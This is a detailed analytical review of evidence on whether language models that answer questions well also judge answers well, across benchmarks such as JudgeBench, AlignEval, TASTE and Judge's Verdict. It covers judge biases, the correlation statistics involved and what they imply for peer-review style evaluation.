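Across all 23 models, the correlation was slightly higher when Claude's verdicts were the standard for judging. It should have been lower if GPT-4o's preferences had produced the link. The correlation is still 0.81 in the last row, which uses no model as a standard.

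Shared preferences may still explain some of the correlation. GPT-4o and Claude may favour similar answers, and the Claude version of AlignEval uses only pairs on which GPT-4o was consistent. Both versions also seem to favour models related to the reference judge. But a common standard can't explain most of the correlation across the full set of models.

### Models of similar ability

The last column of the table shows a bigger problem for the consistency assumption. The correlation between judging on the GPT-4o version of AlignEval and the human ranking falls from 0.86 to about 0.36 among the ten models that people ranked highest. It is 0.81 among the other 13.

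The weaker models differ far more as judges than the top ten do. Their AlignEval scores range from 6 to 74, where 100 would be perfect agreement, while the top ten's range from 62 to 81. When models have similar scores, small errors in either measurement can change their order.

A standard formula shows how much a narrower range can lower a correlation. If a straight line relates the two abilities, with the same scatter everywhere, and the spread of one ability shrinks to a fraction *u* of its original size, a correlation of *r* becomes

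r′ = ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²)

With *r* = 0.86 and a spread one-third as large, the correlation falls to 0.49. The same relationship gives a lower correlation when the spread is smaller, so the drop among the top ten doesn't need a special explanation, such as a weaker link between answering and judging in strong models.

The correlation of 0.36 is also very imprecise because it comes from only ten models, and its approximate 95% confidence interval is −0.35 to 0.8. Qwen 2.5 72B was last of the ten in the human ranking but the third-best judge, and leaving it out raises the correlation to 0.61. Part of the difficulty is that the human ranking is itself hard to predict, since GPT-4o reached only 0.55 among these ten models even when it read their answers.

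When the models in a peer-review pool are close in ability, a weak link between answering and judging does limited harm if their reviews have nearly equal weight, because the reviewers are nearly equal too. It matters more when a method turns small differences in score into large differences in weight, or removes the lowest scorers as reviewers. If ten models are close in ability, dropping the six with the lowest scores is close to dropping six at random.

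### Solving and judging the same problems

Answers to mathematics and programming problems are right or wrong, whereas preferences can depend on taste. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) tests judges on answers to such problems. It includes only problems that GPT-4o got right on some attempts and wrong on others. Each of the 350 items pairs a correct answer with an incorrect one, both by GPT-4o, so a judge can't rely on differences in style between models.

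A judge sees each pair in both orders, and contradicting itself counts as a mistake. A judge that guessed at random each time would therefore score about 25%, although Tan and colleagues give 50% as the score for random guessing.

They also had four models solve the underlying problems themselves.

| Model | All problems: solved, judged (%) | Mathematics: solved, judged (%) | Coding: solved, judged (%) |
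|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.6, 64.3 | 60.7, 66.1 | 88.1, 64.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.7, 56.9 | 67.9, 69.6 | 66.7, 50.0 |
| GPT-4o | 54.6, 56.6 | 58.9, 75.0 | 73.8, 59.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.3, 47.1 | 37.5, 64.3 | 64.3, 26.2 |

(The paper seems to have swapped Llama's solving scores for mathematics and reasoning, because they correspond to whole numbers of problems only the other way round. The table corrects for this.)

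Overall, the models rank in the same order at answering and judging, and Tan and colleagues conclude that the two abilities are highly correlated. The order also matches in coding, even though every model judged programs much less accurately than it wrote them. It differs in mathematics, where GPT-4o ranked third at solving and first at judging.

With only four models, the two rankings would match exactly one time in 24 even if answering and judging were unrelated. Llama also ranked above GPT-4o as a judge by only one pair out of 350.

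The ranking also depends partly on which problems are chosen and whose answers are judged. GPT-4o's own inconsistency determined which problems were included, which probably lowered its scores in both roles. When Tan and colleagues built a second set of pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, Claude's accuracy as a judge fell to 44.8%, and GPT-4o came first with 53.9%.

*JudgeBench* also shows that training can improve judging separately from answering. Llama 3.1 8B scored 40.9%, but a version that the company Skywork trained as a judge scored 53.4%, slightly above the ordinary Llama 3.1 70B. This training presumably didn't make the 8B model as good at answering as the 70B model. The link between answering and judging is therefore more likely to hold among general-purpose chatbots than in a pool that includes specialised judges.

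Extra reasoning before a verdict can also change how well a model judges. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 70.6% at its low reasoning setting, 76.6% at medium and 80.9% at high. A reviewer weight therefore applies to a model at a particular setting, and a weight learned from answers written at the high setting may be wrong for verdicts given at the low one.

### When judging varies less than answering

Some studies from 2026 find that models differ widely in answering but only slightly in judging. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) had eight models write mathematics questions, answer one another's questions and look for errors in the answers. With GPT-5.4 as the reference judge, the share of correct answers ranged from 16% for GPT-3.5 to 99% for DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale. GPT-5.4 agreed with between 88% and 96% of each model's critiques.

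The Spearman correlation calculated from those two columns is about 0.17. It rises to 0.57 without GPT-3.5, which was the worst at answering but had the second-highest agreement rate for its critiques. If each model's verdicts were weighted in proportion to its answer score, GPT-3.5's would count about a sixth as much as GPT-5.2's, although GPT-5.4 agreed with the two models' critiques about equally often.

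This comparison probably favours the weak models. Each model criticised answers to questions it had written, and a question entered the test only if the model's own answer to it had survived criticism. GPT-3.5 may therefore have criticised answers to easier questions.

The agreement rate also seems to leave out missed errors. Marro and colleagues report an F1 score for each model, which combines the share of its critiques that are right with the share of errors it catches. Apart from rounding, each score equals 2*p*/(1 + *p*), where *p* is the agreement rate, which is the F1 score when the share of errors caught is set at 100%. If missed errors were left out, the figures show that the models' criticisms were usually right, but not that weak models found most of the errors.

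A broader measure from the same study, "benchmarker strength", correlated more strongly with answering strength (Spearman correlation 0.69). It combines skill at writing hard but solvable questions with skill at spotting errors in other models' answers. This measure can't isolate judging either, because a model can earn a high score by writing difficult questions.

Newer models show a similar pattern on engineering problems. In *TrussTutor-Bench*, Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models 200 problems about the forces in trusses, the frameworks of bars used in bridges and roofs. The models solved between 64.5% and 97% of the problems. They then had to name the incorrect step in worked solutions that each contained one error. GPT-5.6 Luna, which solved the fewest problems, still found 91.4% of the errors of one of the two types, and no model scored below 90% on either type.

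However, these solutions were all wrong, and the error was almost always in the same place, so a model that finds fault with everything could do well. A third test used correct solutions, each with a message from a student insisting that the work was wrong. Gemini 4 Argon confirmed that 98.5% of these solutions were correct. GLM-5.3-Flash confirmed only 46.5%, although it had found more than 90% of the errors in the faulty solutions.

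Across 11 of the models, the calculated correlation between solving the problems and confirming correct work is about 0.53. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked second at solving but seventh at confirming, and Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked fifth at solving but eleventh at confirming. This test measures resistance to pressure as well as judging, and reviewers in anonymous peer review face no such pressure. But it shows that a current model can solve a problem and still reject a correct solution to it.

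### Is there a single ranking of judges?

Different tests can rank the same judges differently. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 models on three judging benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench, which scores judges against human preference, and 20th on *JudgeBench*, which scores them against correctness. MiniMax M2.7 ranked 17th on MT-Bench and fifth on *JudgeBench*.

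Calculated from the judges' kappa scores, the Spearman correlation between the *JudgeBench* and MT-Bench rankings is only about 0.5, so no ranking of models by how well they answer could closely match both. The correlation between *JudgeBench* and RewardBench, another set of better and worse answers, is about 0.89.

MT-Bench is probably less reliable than JudgeBench at ranking strong judges. All 21 models had kappas between 0.38 and 0.51 on MT-Bench, and neighbours in the ranking differed by an average of 0.006, which is too small to measure well with about 2,400 comparisons. On JudgeBench, the kappas ranged from 0.27 to 0.88. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were the top two on both benchmarks, so the best judges were easier to identify than the order of those below them.

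Averaging several judging tests should reduce this noise. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tests 12 models built to make quick decisions. It averages each model's accuracy on *JudgeBench* and two other judging benchmarks, then compares these averages with the models' places on a general leaderboard that has no judging task. The Spearman correlation was 0.95, or 0.90 without three models that the leaderboard lists in newer versions than those tested. The leaderboard and the judging tests are separate, so one reference judge can't have produced the correlation. But these models choose between options, which is already close to judging, instead of writing long answers.

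The best current models also differ more as judges on some tasks than on others. In *Puzzling-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol marked the same 1,540 puzzle answers, and each pair of judges agreed on 95% to 97% of them. Because their verdicts were so similar, almost any weighting of the judges would give nearly the same ranking of the answers.

*RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a harder task and found wide differences between judges. It gave 21 models pairs of long conversations in which one conversation of each pair had a single flaw. A judge earned credit only if it picked the better conversation, found the flawed turn and named the type of flaw. The judges' ratings spanned nearly 1,200 Elo points, which on the usual scale means the best judge's odds of success on a given pair were almost a thousand times the worst judge's. Several models with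 freely downloadable weights ranked above leading commercial ones. Tang and colleagues didn't test how well the models hold such conversations themselves, so the study can't show whether the better judges also gave better answers.

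## Does a model judge better on questions it can answer?

A model usually judges better on questions it can answer, but simple comparisons exaggerate the difference. Questions one model can answer tend to be easy for other models too, so most of the answers it judges on those questions are correct. Models are better at accepting correct answers than at rejecting wrong ones, so they look like better judges on easy questions whether or not their own knowledge helps.

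### Eleven judges on 21 tasks

Lin and colleagues tested 11 judges, including Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 405B, on answers from three generally weaker models: Ministral 8B and the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1. Fourteen of the 21 tasks are subjects from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. Three are sets of math word problems, and four use conversations that people rated. Each task has 100 questions, so each judge gave 300 verdicts per task. The prompt told the judge to solve the question first and then say whether the other model's answer was correct.

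In the four conversation tasks, a model answers by picking the better of two replies and judges by saying whether another model picked correctly. These tasks therefore don't test whether models that write well also judge writing well.

Judges did far better on questions they had answered correctly themselves. On MMLU-Pro, Llama 3.1 405B had an F1 score of 88.8 on those questions and 32.7 on the rest. The smallest gap for any judge on MMLU-Pro was 31.5 points.

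The F1 score here combines the share of accepted answers that are correct with the share of correct answers that the judge accepts. A judge that accepts every answer without reading it has an F1 score of 2*p*/(1 + *p*), where *p* is the share of answers that are correct. If 80% of the other models' answers were correct on the questions the judge can answer, and 20% on the rest, this judge would score 89 and 33, almost the same as Llama.

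Real judges reject some answers, but they accept too many. On MMLU-Pro, the share of answers that each of the 11 judges accepted was 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the share that were correct. *SLMJury* (2026) finds the same tendency in small models. Among its three best judges, 60–65% of mistakes came from accepting a wrong answer.

This bias is especially harmful when most answers are wrong. In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026), which uses questions about a type of solar cell, only 20.4% of the answers were correct. Without an answer key, Qwen3-8B accepted 58% of the wrong answers and Qwen3-14B accepted 46%. Overall, they judged 62% and 48% of the answers correct.

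### Holding the judged answer fixed

To separate the judge's knowledge from this bias, Lin and colleagues record three yes-or-no facts about each verdict. G is 1 if the judge answered the question correctly itself, J is 1 if its verdict was right, and A is 1 if the answer it judged was correct. The *partial correlation* between G and J measures how closely they are related after removing what a straight-line relationship with A can explain:

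r(G, J | A) = (r_GJ − r_GA · r_JA) / √((1 − r_GA²)(1 − r_JA²))

where r_GJ is the ordinary correlation between G and J, and likewise for the other pairs.

Suppose a judge answers 100 questions correctly and 100 incorrectly. It accepts 90% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones, whether or not it knows the answer.

| Judge's own answer | Right verdicts on correct answers | Right verdicts on wrong answers | All right verdicts |
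|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 72 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 80 of 100 |
| Incorrect | 18 of 20 | 32 of 80 | 50 of 100 |

Knowing the answer made no difference to this judge, although it appears to be much better on questions it can answer. The ordinary correlation between G and J is 0.31, but G has a correlation of 0.60 with A, and J has a correlation of 0.52 with A. The product of those two correlations is also 0.31, so the partial correlation between G and J, controlling for A, is correctly zero.

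Lin and colleagues report 33 partial correlations, one for each judge on each of three question sets (MMLU-Pro, a mathematics set and a writing set). Twenty-five were below 0.3 and the other eight between 0.3 and 0.5. On MMLU-Pro, which has by far the most questions, the correlations ranged from 0.13 to 0.29. Lin and colleagues conclude that judging ability is largely independent of answering ability.

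That conclusion seems too strong, because a low correlation between two yes-or-no variables can reflect a large difference in accuracy. Suppose a judge answers half the questions correctly and gets 75% of its verdicts right. If A plays no part, a correlation of 0.25 means that about 86% of its verdicts are right on the questions it can answer and about 64% on the others.

Correlations above 0.5, which the paper calls strong, are also very hard to reach. If a judge knows half the answers, is always right when it knows the answer, and tosses a coin when it doesn't, the correlation between G and J is only 0.58. If G and A have a correlation of 0.60, as in the table, the partial correlation is 0.49, which falls short of "strong" even though the judge's accuracy depends entirely on knowing the answer.

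### Giving the judge its own answer

A model's judgments don't always reflect its ability to answer the question. *The Generative AI Paradox on Evaluation* (2024) describes a case in which GPT-4 answered a question correctly and then misjudged the same answer. To make judgments depend more on this ability, Lin and colleagues put the judge's own earlier answer into the prompt as a reference answer, a method they call self-reference.

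The partial correlations rose by about 0.35 on average, and 22 of the 33 were above 0.5. The judges also became much better at rejecting wrong answers to MMLU-Pro questions they had answered correctly themselves. Their scores on those answers rose from 0.46–0.75 to 0.78–0.97, where 1 is perfect.

When models used their own answers as a reference, they became worse at judging responses to questions they had answered incorrectly, because the reference was wrong. On MMLU-Pro, this self-reference improved judging overall only for models that answered more than half the questions correctly. Lin and colleagues expect this threshold to differ on other tests.

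The higher correlations result mostly from the method, so they don't confirm the consistency assumption. Suppose a judge only checks whether another model's answer matches its own. Its verdict is right whenever its own answer is right. If there are only two options, its verdict is also wrong whenever its own answer is wrong, because it accepts the same wrong answer and rejects the correct one. J is then identical to G, so their correlation is 1.

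Self-reference raised the partial correlation to as high as 0.93 on the writing task, where the model chooses between two replies or declares a tie. The correlations were lower on MMLU-Pro, between 0.41 and 0.59. This may be because MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, so a judge with a wrong answer can still correctly reject a different wrong answer.

Self-reference could make the assumption hold more often in peer review, since models with more correct answers would have better references. But if reviewers mainly check whether an answer matches their own, shared mistakes could distort the ranking, as in the method by Dhurandhar and colleagues. It's also unclear how a reviewer should use its own letter of complaint to judge a different but equally good one.

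### What happens when the judge doesn't know the answer?

Pairs of answers provide a cleaner test, because a judge that must choose one can't call both correct. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) collected 1,200 answers from six models to questions on finance, mathematics and reasoning. Three analysts checked each answer. The researchers then built 604 pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer, and asked five of the models to pick the correct one.

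The table gives Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, between each judge and the analysts. In each cell, the first figure is for questions the judge had answered correctly and the second is for the rest.

| Judge | No reference | Its own answer as reference | Human-written reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78, 0.30 | 0.86, 0.16 | 0.92, 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79, 0.39 | 0.86, 0.35 | 0.93, 0.92 |
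| Phi-4 | 0.67, −0.08 | 0.88, −0.08 | 0.91, 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65, 0.21 | 0.69, 0.14 | 0.78, 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31, 0.13 | 0.53, 0.02 | 0.77, 0.56 |

If the correct answer comes first in half the pairs, GPT-4o's kappas when it judged without a reference answer correspond to about 89% and 65% accuracy. Phi-4 judged no better than chance on questions it couldn't answer.

The last column is the best evidence that the judges' lack of knowledge causes much of the gap. The questions GPT-4o answered incorrectly are presumably harder, and mistakes in other models' answers to them may be harder to spot. But GPT-4o's kappa on those same questions rose from 0.30 to 0.83 when it received a correct reference, and fell to 0.16 when it received its own wrong answer instead.

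But part of the gap without a reference may come from self-preference, because the pairs include the judges' own answers. If three of the six models answer a question correctly, a third of the possible pairs include any given judge's answer. Favouring its own answer makes a judge more accurate when that answer is correct and less accurate when it is wrong, which can look like a link between answering a question correctly and judging it well. Krumdick and colleagues found that judges were more likely to accept a wrong answer if it was their own.

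A judge's own knowledge can still affect its verdict when it is given a reference answer. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) finds that judges often fail to follow a reference that conflicts with what they learned in training. Krumdick and colleagues also saw judges overrule deliberately wrong references, which led to the right verdict but went against the instructions.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, used 15 models both to solve problems and to check solutions. The models' written reasoning shows that, when checking, they tended to work out their own solution and compare it with the one they were given. On hard problems, when they rejected a correct answer, their own working contained a mistake in 39.1% of cases. Failing to solve the problem is therefore an important cause of wrong rejections, but most wrong rejections involved no such mistake.

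The same study found that models recognised correct answers more often on easier problems but weren't consistently better at catching wrong ones. So a judge that can probably solve a problem may still accept another model's mistake.

### When correct answers are rare

A model may answer the same question correctly on some attempts and incorrectly on others. In *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-V4-Flash answer each of 15,336 questions many times, then rank its answers from best to worst in small sets. They measured its reliability as a judge by how often it ranked a correct answer above a wrong one, which would be 50% for guessing.

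On the questions with the smallest share of correct answers, DeepSeek did worse than guessing. Its reliability rose steeply as correct answers became more common, and the fitted curve was halfway up when 14.7% of the answers were correct. The pattern was similar when every set contained two correct and six wrong answers, so it wasn't just a result of having more correct answers to choose from.

DeepSeek judged better on the questions it solved more often, which looks like a link between answering and judging at the level of individual questions. But another model, Mimo v2.5, also ranked DeepSeek's answers more reliably on those questions. Either the same questions are difficult for both models, or DeepSeek's wrong answers are especially convincing on the questions it solves less often.

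Another comparison suggests that the judge's own ability matters. When DeepSeek ranked answers that Mimo had written with its optional reasoning turned off, the share of correct answers made almost no difference to DeepSeek's reliability. With Mimo's reasoning turned on, DeepSeek's reliability again rose steeply with that share. This is probably because Mimo, without reasoning, fails many questions that DeepSeek can solve. In sets of 16 answers written without reasoning, the most common answer was correct 20% of the time, but the answer DeepSeek ranked first was correct 58% of the time.

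Ji and colleagues conclude that a judge's reliability varies. In peer review, a single weight for a reviewer therefore averages its reliability over questions and over the models whose answers it judges.

### Why both findings can be true

Lin and colleagues find only a weak link within each model between answering a question correctly and judging answers to it correctly, yet across their 11 judges, the models that answer better usually judge better. In an invented example of how this can happen, each model's verdicts are 20 percentage points more accurate on questions it can answer.

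| Model | Questions answered correctly | Verdicts right where it knew the answer | Verdicts right where it didn't | All verdicts right | Question-level correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 88% | 68% | 86% | 0.17 |
| B | 70% | 82% | 62% | 76% | 0.21 |
| C | 50% | 76% | 56% | 66% | 0.21 |
| D | 30% | 70% | 50% | 56% | 0.18 |

The question-level correlations are as weak as those on MMLU-Pro, but the models rank in the same order at answering and judging. A is 30 points more accurate than D as a judge. Knowing more answers accounts for 12 of those points, because the share of questions A can answer is 60 percentage points higher than D's, and knowing the answer adds 20 points to judging accuracy. The other 18 come from A being the better judge whether or not it knows the answer.

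The order would be the same without those 18 points. If every model judged with 80% accuracy on questions it could answer and 60% on the rest, their overall accuracies would be 78%, 74%, 70% and 66%. A single verdict depends on many things besides whether the model can answer the question, so the question-level correlation is low. Over thousands of verdicts, most of that variation averages out, and even a modest benefit from being able to answer can rank the models as judges in the same order as their answering accuracy.

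Lin and colleagues warn against choosing a judge by how well it answers, but each of their partial correlations covers only one model, so the correlations don't test whether this is a bad way to choose between models.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) also reports that models that solve more problems tend to check solutions more accurately. But differences in strictness can hide this link. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), models wrote and checked mathematical proofs for the same 31 problems. Their performance at writing proofs had a Spearman correlation of 0.78 with rejecting invalid proofs, but only 0.21 with a measure that also counts accepting valid ones. GPT-5.5 was among the best at writing proofs but rejected many valid ones, while some weaker models were too lenient.

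Peer review needs the ranking-level link because each reviewer has a single weight for all questions. A different weight for each question could make use of the question-level link, but without an answer key, the program has no record of which questions a reviewer can answer. *UPME* partly avoids this problem by letting reviewers write their own questions.

The link between how well models answer and how well they judge varies with question difficulty. Zhou and colleagues measured how accurately 15 models checked solutions, giving equal weight to correct and incorrect ones. On problems of medium difficulty, accuracy rose steadily with the checker's solving ability (Pearson correlation above 0.9). On hard problems, which 10–30% of attempts solved, stronger models had little or no advantage. Weighting judges by score can therefore help on medium-difficulty questions but do almost nothing on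 the hardest ones, where the best models are most likely to give different answers.

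## On which tasks do good answerers judge badly, or weak answerers judge well?

A model can be better at answering than at judging, or the reverse, when a verdict depends on something other than solving the problem. Strong models can be bad at noticing what an answer leaves out, or at predicting which research proposals experts will prefer. Weaker models can judge well if someone gives them the correct answer or their developers trained them to judge.

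### Noticing what an answer leaves out

*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven judges on four kinds of flaw. It started from correct answers to 2,092 questions about medicine, law, science, logic, arithmetic and common misconceptions. GPT-4o wrote a flawed version of each answer by inventing a fact, reversing a logical relationship, turning a qualified claim into an absolute one, or leaving out an essential condition, such as a group of patients who shouldn't take a drug. Each kind of flaw had 523 pairs of answers, and the judges had to pick the better answer in each pair with the two shown in both orders.

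The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts. The "overall" column also includes two rewritten versions of each pair, one in a more formal style and one with the flawed answer padded to about twice its length.

| Judge | Overall | Invented fact | Reversed logic | Overclaim | Omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97 | 97 | 99 | 99 | 86 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94 | 94 | 97 | 99 | 93 |
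| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91 | 91 | 99 | 99 | 94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90 | 92 | 98 | 96 | 92 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80 | 81 | 93 | 97 | 95 |
| GPT-4o | 79 | 80 | 95 | 97 | 94 |
| GPT-4o mini | 71 | 67 | 88 | 94 | 95 |

The judges rank almost the same on invented facts as they do overall. On omissions the ranking nearly reverses (Spearman correlation of about −0.8, calculated from the rounded figures). But six of the seven judges are within three points of one another on omissions, so the main finding is that Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best judge overall, is unusually weak there.

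"Best" here means best at judging, because Li and colleagues didn't measure how well the seven models answer questions. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a much stronger general model than GPT-4o mini, so the result probably counts against the consistency assumption for this kind of flaw.

Answer length may explain part of the reversal. Leaving out a condition makes the flawed answer shorter, so a judge that favours long answers will tend to pick the correct one just because it is longer. Inventing a fact makes the flawed answer longer, which misleads the same judge. GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and Llama, the judges most easily misled by padding, were also the worst on invented facts and among the best on omissions.

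A second test fits this explanation less well. Gemini 2.5 Pro made 139 harder pairs by adding correct statements to the flawed answers and small flaws to the good ones. The additions should have hurt judges that favour length. But Llama (57%) and GPT-4o mini (52%) again did best on the 30 omission pairs, while the other five judges scored between 33% and 38%. GPT-4o mini scored near chance and came second only because those five did worse than chance. The correlation between overall accuracy and accuracy on omissions was −0.33.

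The researchers then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write new flawed answers to 200 of the original questions, 50 for each kind of flaw. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came last at judging omissions, and GPT-4o mini tied for first. The correlation was −0.27. The judges' scores on omissions spanned only ten points, about the margin of error on a single score. With seven judges, neither correlation is reliably different from zero. The three tests are good evidence that overall accuracy doesn't predict how well a judge notices omissions, but only weak evidence that worse judges notice them better.

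The usual ranking of judges was much more stable when Li and colleagues measured how often each judge gave the right verdict with the answers shown in both orders. Across six benchmarks, the average Spearman correlation between the judges' rankings was 0.87. One benchmark, JudgeBench-Pro, which adds misleading features to problems like those in JudgeBench, lowered every judge's score but left their ranking unchanged. The top judge still depended on the material. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right in both orders on 87% of JudgeBench pairs, compared with 68% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

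### Marking against a correct answer

A judge needs less knowledge of its own if it can see the correct answer. In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) had human experts and 54 models compare 1,994 answers with reference answers and give each full, half or no credit. Three experts marked each answer.

The table shows how closely some of the models matched the experts. The experts' average kappa with one another was 0.801.

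| Judge | Correlation with experts' average mark | Kappa with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.880 | 0.811 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.879 | 0.813 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.879 | 0.812 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.874 | 0.806 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.862 | 0.790 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.847 | 0.768 |

Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B, both open models from early 2024, agreed with the experts slightly more than the experts agreed with one another. GPT-5's chat version had a correlation of only 0.809, just above the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B at 0.800. Qwen3-4B and GPT-4o tied at 0.818.

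Han and colleagues conclude that a judge's quality depends on how developers train it as well as on its size. Their comparison can't separate the effect of training from other differences between the models. A simpler explanation is that the judges had reference answers, and comparing two texts may take little knowledge of the subject. The remaining differences may come from how generously each model gives half marks. Mixtral also wrote some of the answers, which may have helped it if it favours its own.

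This is a weak test of the consistency assumption for open-ended questions, which have no reference answer, but it is relevant when *PiCO* gives reviewers one.

### Convincing explanations and strict judges

Answers often come with an explanation, which can help a judge find a mistake or lead it to overlook one. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) had ten models judge answers with and without the reasoning behind them. They classed GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as strong, partly because these three had answered more factual questions correctly than the other models.

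The table covers 500 factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset. In each cell, the first figure is the percentage of correct verdicts when the judge saw only the answer, and the second is the percentage when it also saw the reasoning.

| Judge | Answers by Qwen3-8B | Answers by DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.6, 28.4 | 77.8, 47.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.2, 33.2 | 75.8, 50.6 |
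| GPT-4o | 74.0, 74.0 | 88.0, 51.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 63.4, 76.2 | 80.4, 49.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8, 84.0 | 90.0, 55.8 |

Showing judges Qwen3-8B's reasoning widened the gap between strong and weak judges. Only 23% of Qwen3-8B's answers were correct, but when the judges could see its reasoning, Qwen3-8B accepted 88% of its own answers, while Claude accepted 19% of them.

DeepSeek's more polished reasoning nearly erased the gap. A judge that accepted every DeepSeek answer would have been right 46% of the time, and no judge in the table that saw the reasoning beat that by more than ten percentage points. Clear differences in judging ability within a pool can therefore nearly disappear when its members write convincing explanations instead of clumsy ones.

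Strong judges can also overreact to clumsy writing. When Tu and colleagues put four true but irrelevant statements, such as the freezing point of water, at the start of Qwen3-8B's reasoning, the share of answers DeepSeek accepted fell from 24% to 1%. GPT-4o's rate fell from 49% to 18%. The added statements hadn't changed any of the answers, 45% of which were correct. Llama 3.1 8B still accepted 93%.

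In another comparison, a strong judge appeared worse than a weak one mainly because it was strict. The judges were given only Qwen3-8B's final answers, without the reasoning, to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Llama 3.1 8B gave the right verdict 89% of the time, compared with 66% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But 94% of the answers were correct, so a judge that accepted every answer would have scored higher than both.

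The published rates imply that Claude caught 21 of the 30 wrong answers and Llama caught five. Claude also rejected about a third of the correct answers. If right and wrong answers count equally, Claude's accuracy is 68% and Llama's is 55%. The instructions may have encouraged Claude's strictness, since they told judges to write "certain" if they were sure an answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise.

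This problem should be smaller in *PiCO*, where reviewers choose between two answers, because a reviewer that is equally strict with both can still pick the better one.

### Judging research proposals

Research proposals have no answer key, and experts often disagree about them. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models could predict which AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements in pairs.

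At first, the researchers agreed on only 53% of comparisons, barely more than chance. Baig and colleagues then kept only the 92 pairs, drawn from 50 proposals, where one researcher was strongly confident after the discussion and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers would agree with the chosen preferences 77% of the time.

The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of the preferences. The other 18 scored as low as about 41%, and none was clearly better or worse than chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both are among the best models on general agent benchmarks.

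With 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten points, which is small enough to show that Fable 5 falls short of the human estimate but too large to rank the models. If 19 models guessed at random on every pair, the best would typically score about 60%, the same as Fable 5. A score is clearly worse than guessing only if it is below about 40%. The true uncertainty is larger than ten points because some proposals appear in as many as ten pairs.

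Fable 5's result is probably not all luck. Its score rose from 48% to 60% when it used more reasoning, and it rose by the same amount when it scored proposals one at a time. It also matched 69% of the preferences on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. Given its overall score, it therefore got only about four of the other 18 pairs right.

In those 18 pairs, both proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues found that models tended to favour whichever proposal answered it more directly, despite instructions not to focus on this. When the researchers removed the question from the prompt, the models' accuracy on these pairs rose by 17 percentage points. Some of the failure therefore came from applying a different standard from the experts, rather than from an inability to assess research.

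The experts' preferences may not be right either. The schedule allowed about six minutes to read each proposal and four to discuss it. In a LessWrong forum discussion of *TASTE*, one reader doubted that this was enough time to form a considered opinion, and noted that Fable 5 also used few tokens and couldn't search the web.

In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models designed a series of experiments to solve eight AI research problems, while a separate program wrote the code. Claude Opus 5.5 did better than the best human attempts, reaching the same results with less than half as much computing for its experiments, although the 95% confidence interval runs from only slightly less to less than a quarter as much. This result could make *TASTE* look like a case of good researchers with bad judgment.

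But solving a given problem is different from proposing one worth solving. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu et al., 2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals by six models with work that researchers published the following year. The models did much worse than the researchers, both in the literature they cited and in the ideas they proposed. Models may therefore be mediocre at both writing and judging proposals, which would fit the consistency assumption. To test that assumption, researchers would need to rank the same models on both tasks.

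### Models trained only to judge

Training on verdicts can make a model a better judge without making it a better answerer, as it apparently did for Llama 3.1 8B on *JudgeBench*. Han and colleagues cite another example, Prometheus, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on artificial feedback. When it received a marking guide written for the task, its scores correlated at 0.897 with human scores, which made it comparable to GPT-4 as a judge.

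Weighting judges by their answer scores would undervalue a model that judges well but answers poorly, as *PiCO* did with FastChat-T5. The loss could be large in a pool of small models, where one trained judge might be much better than the rest.

Specialised models often work only within narrow limits. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, Biskupski and Kleber (2026) tested 37 general models and five specialised ones on 534 labelled items, including possibly harmful answers, leaks of personal information and factual claims. They regard most specialised models as too limited to be general judges.

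Prometheus 2, a later version of Prometheus, gave unexpected results with every prompt except its developers' own. The other four specialists were safety filters that return fixed labels such as "safe" and "unsafe". Such a filter may spot dangerous text reliably, but it can't write a letter of complaint or explain which of two letters is better, so it couldn't take part in peer review.

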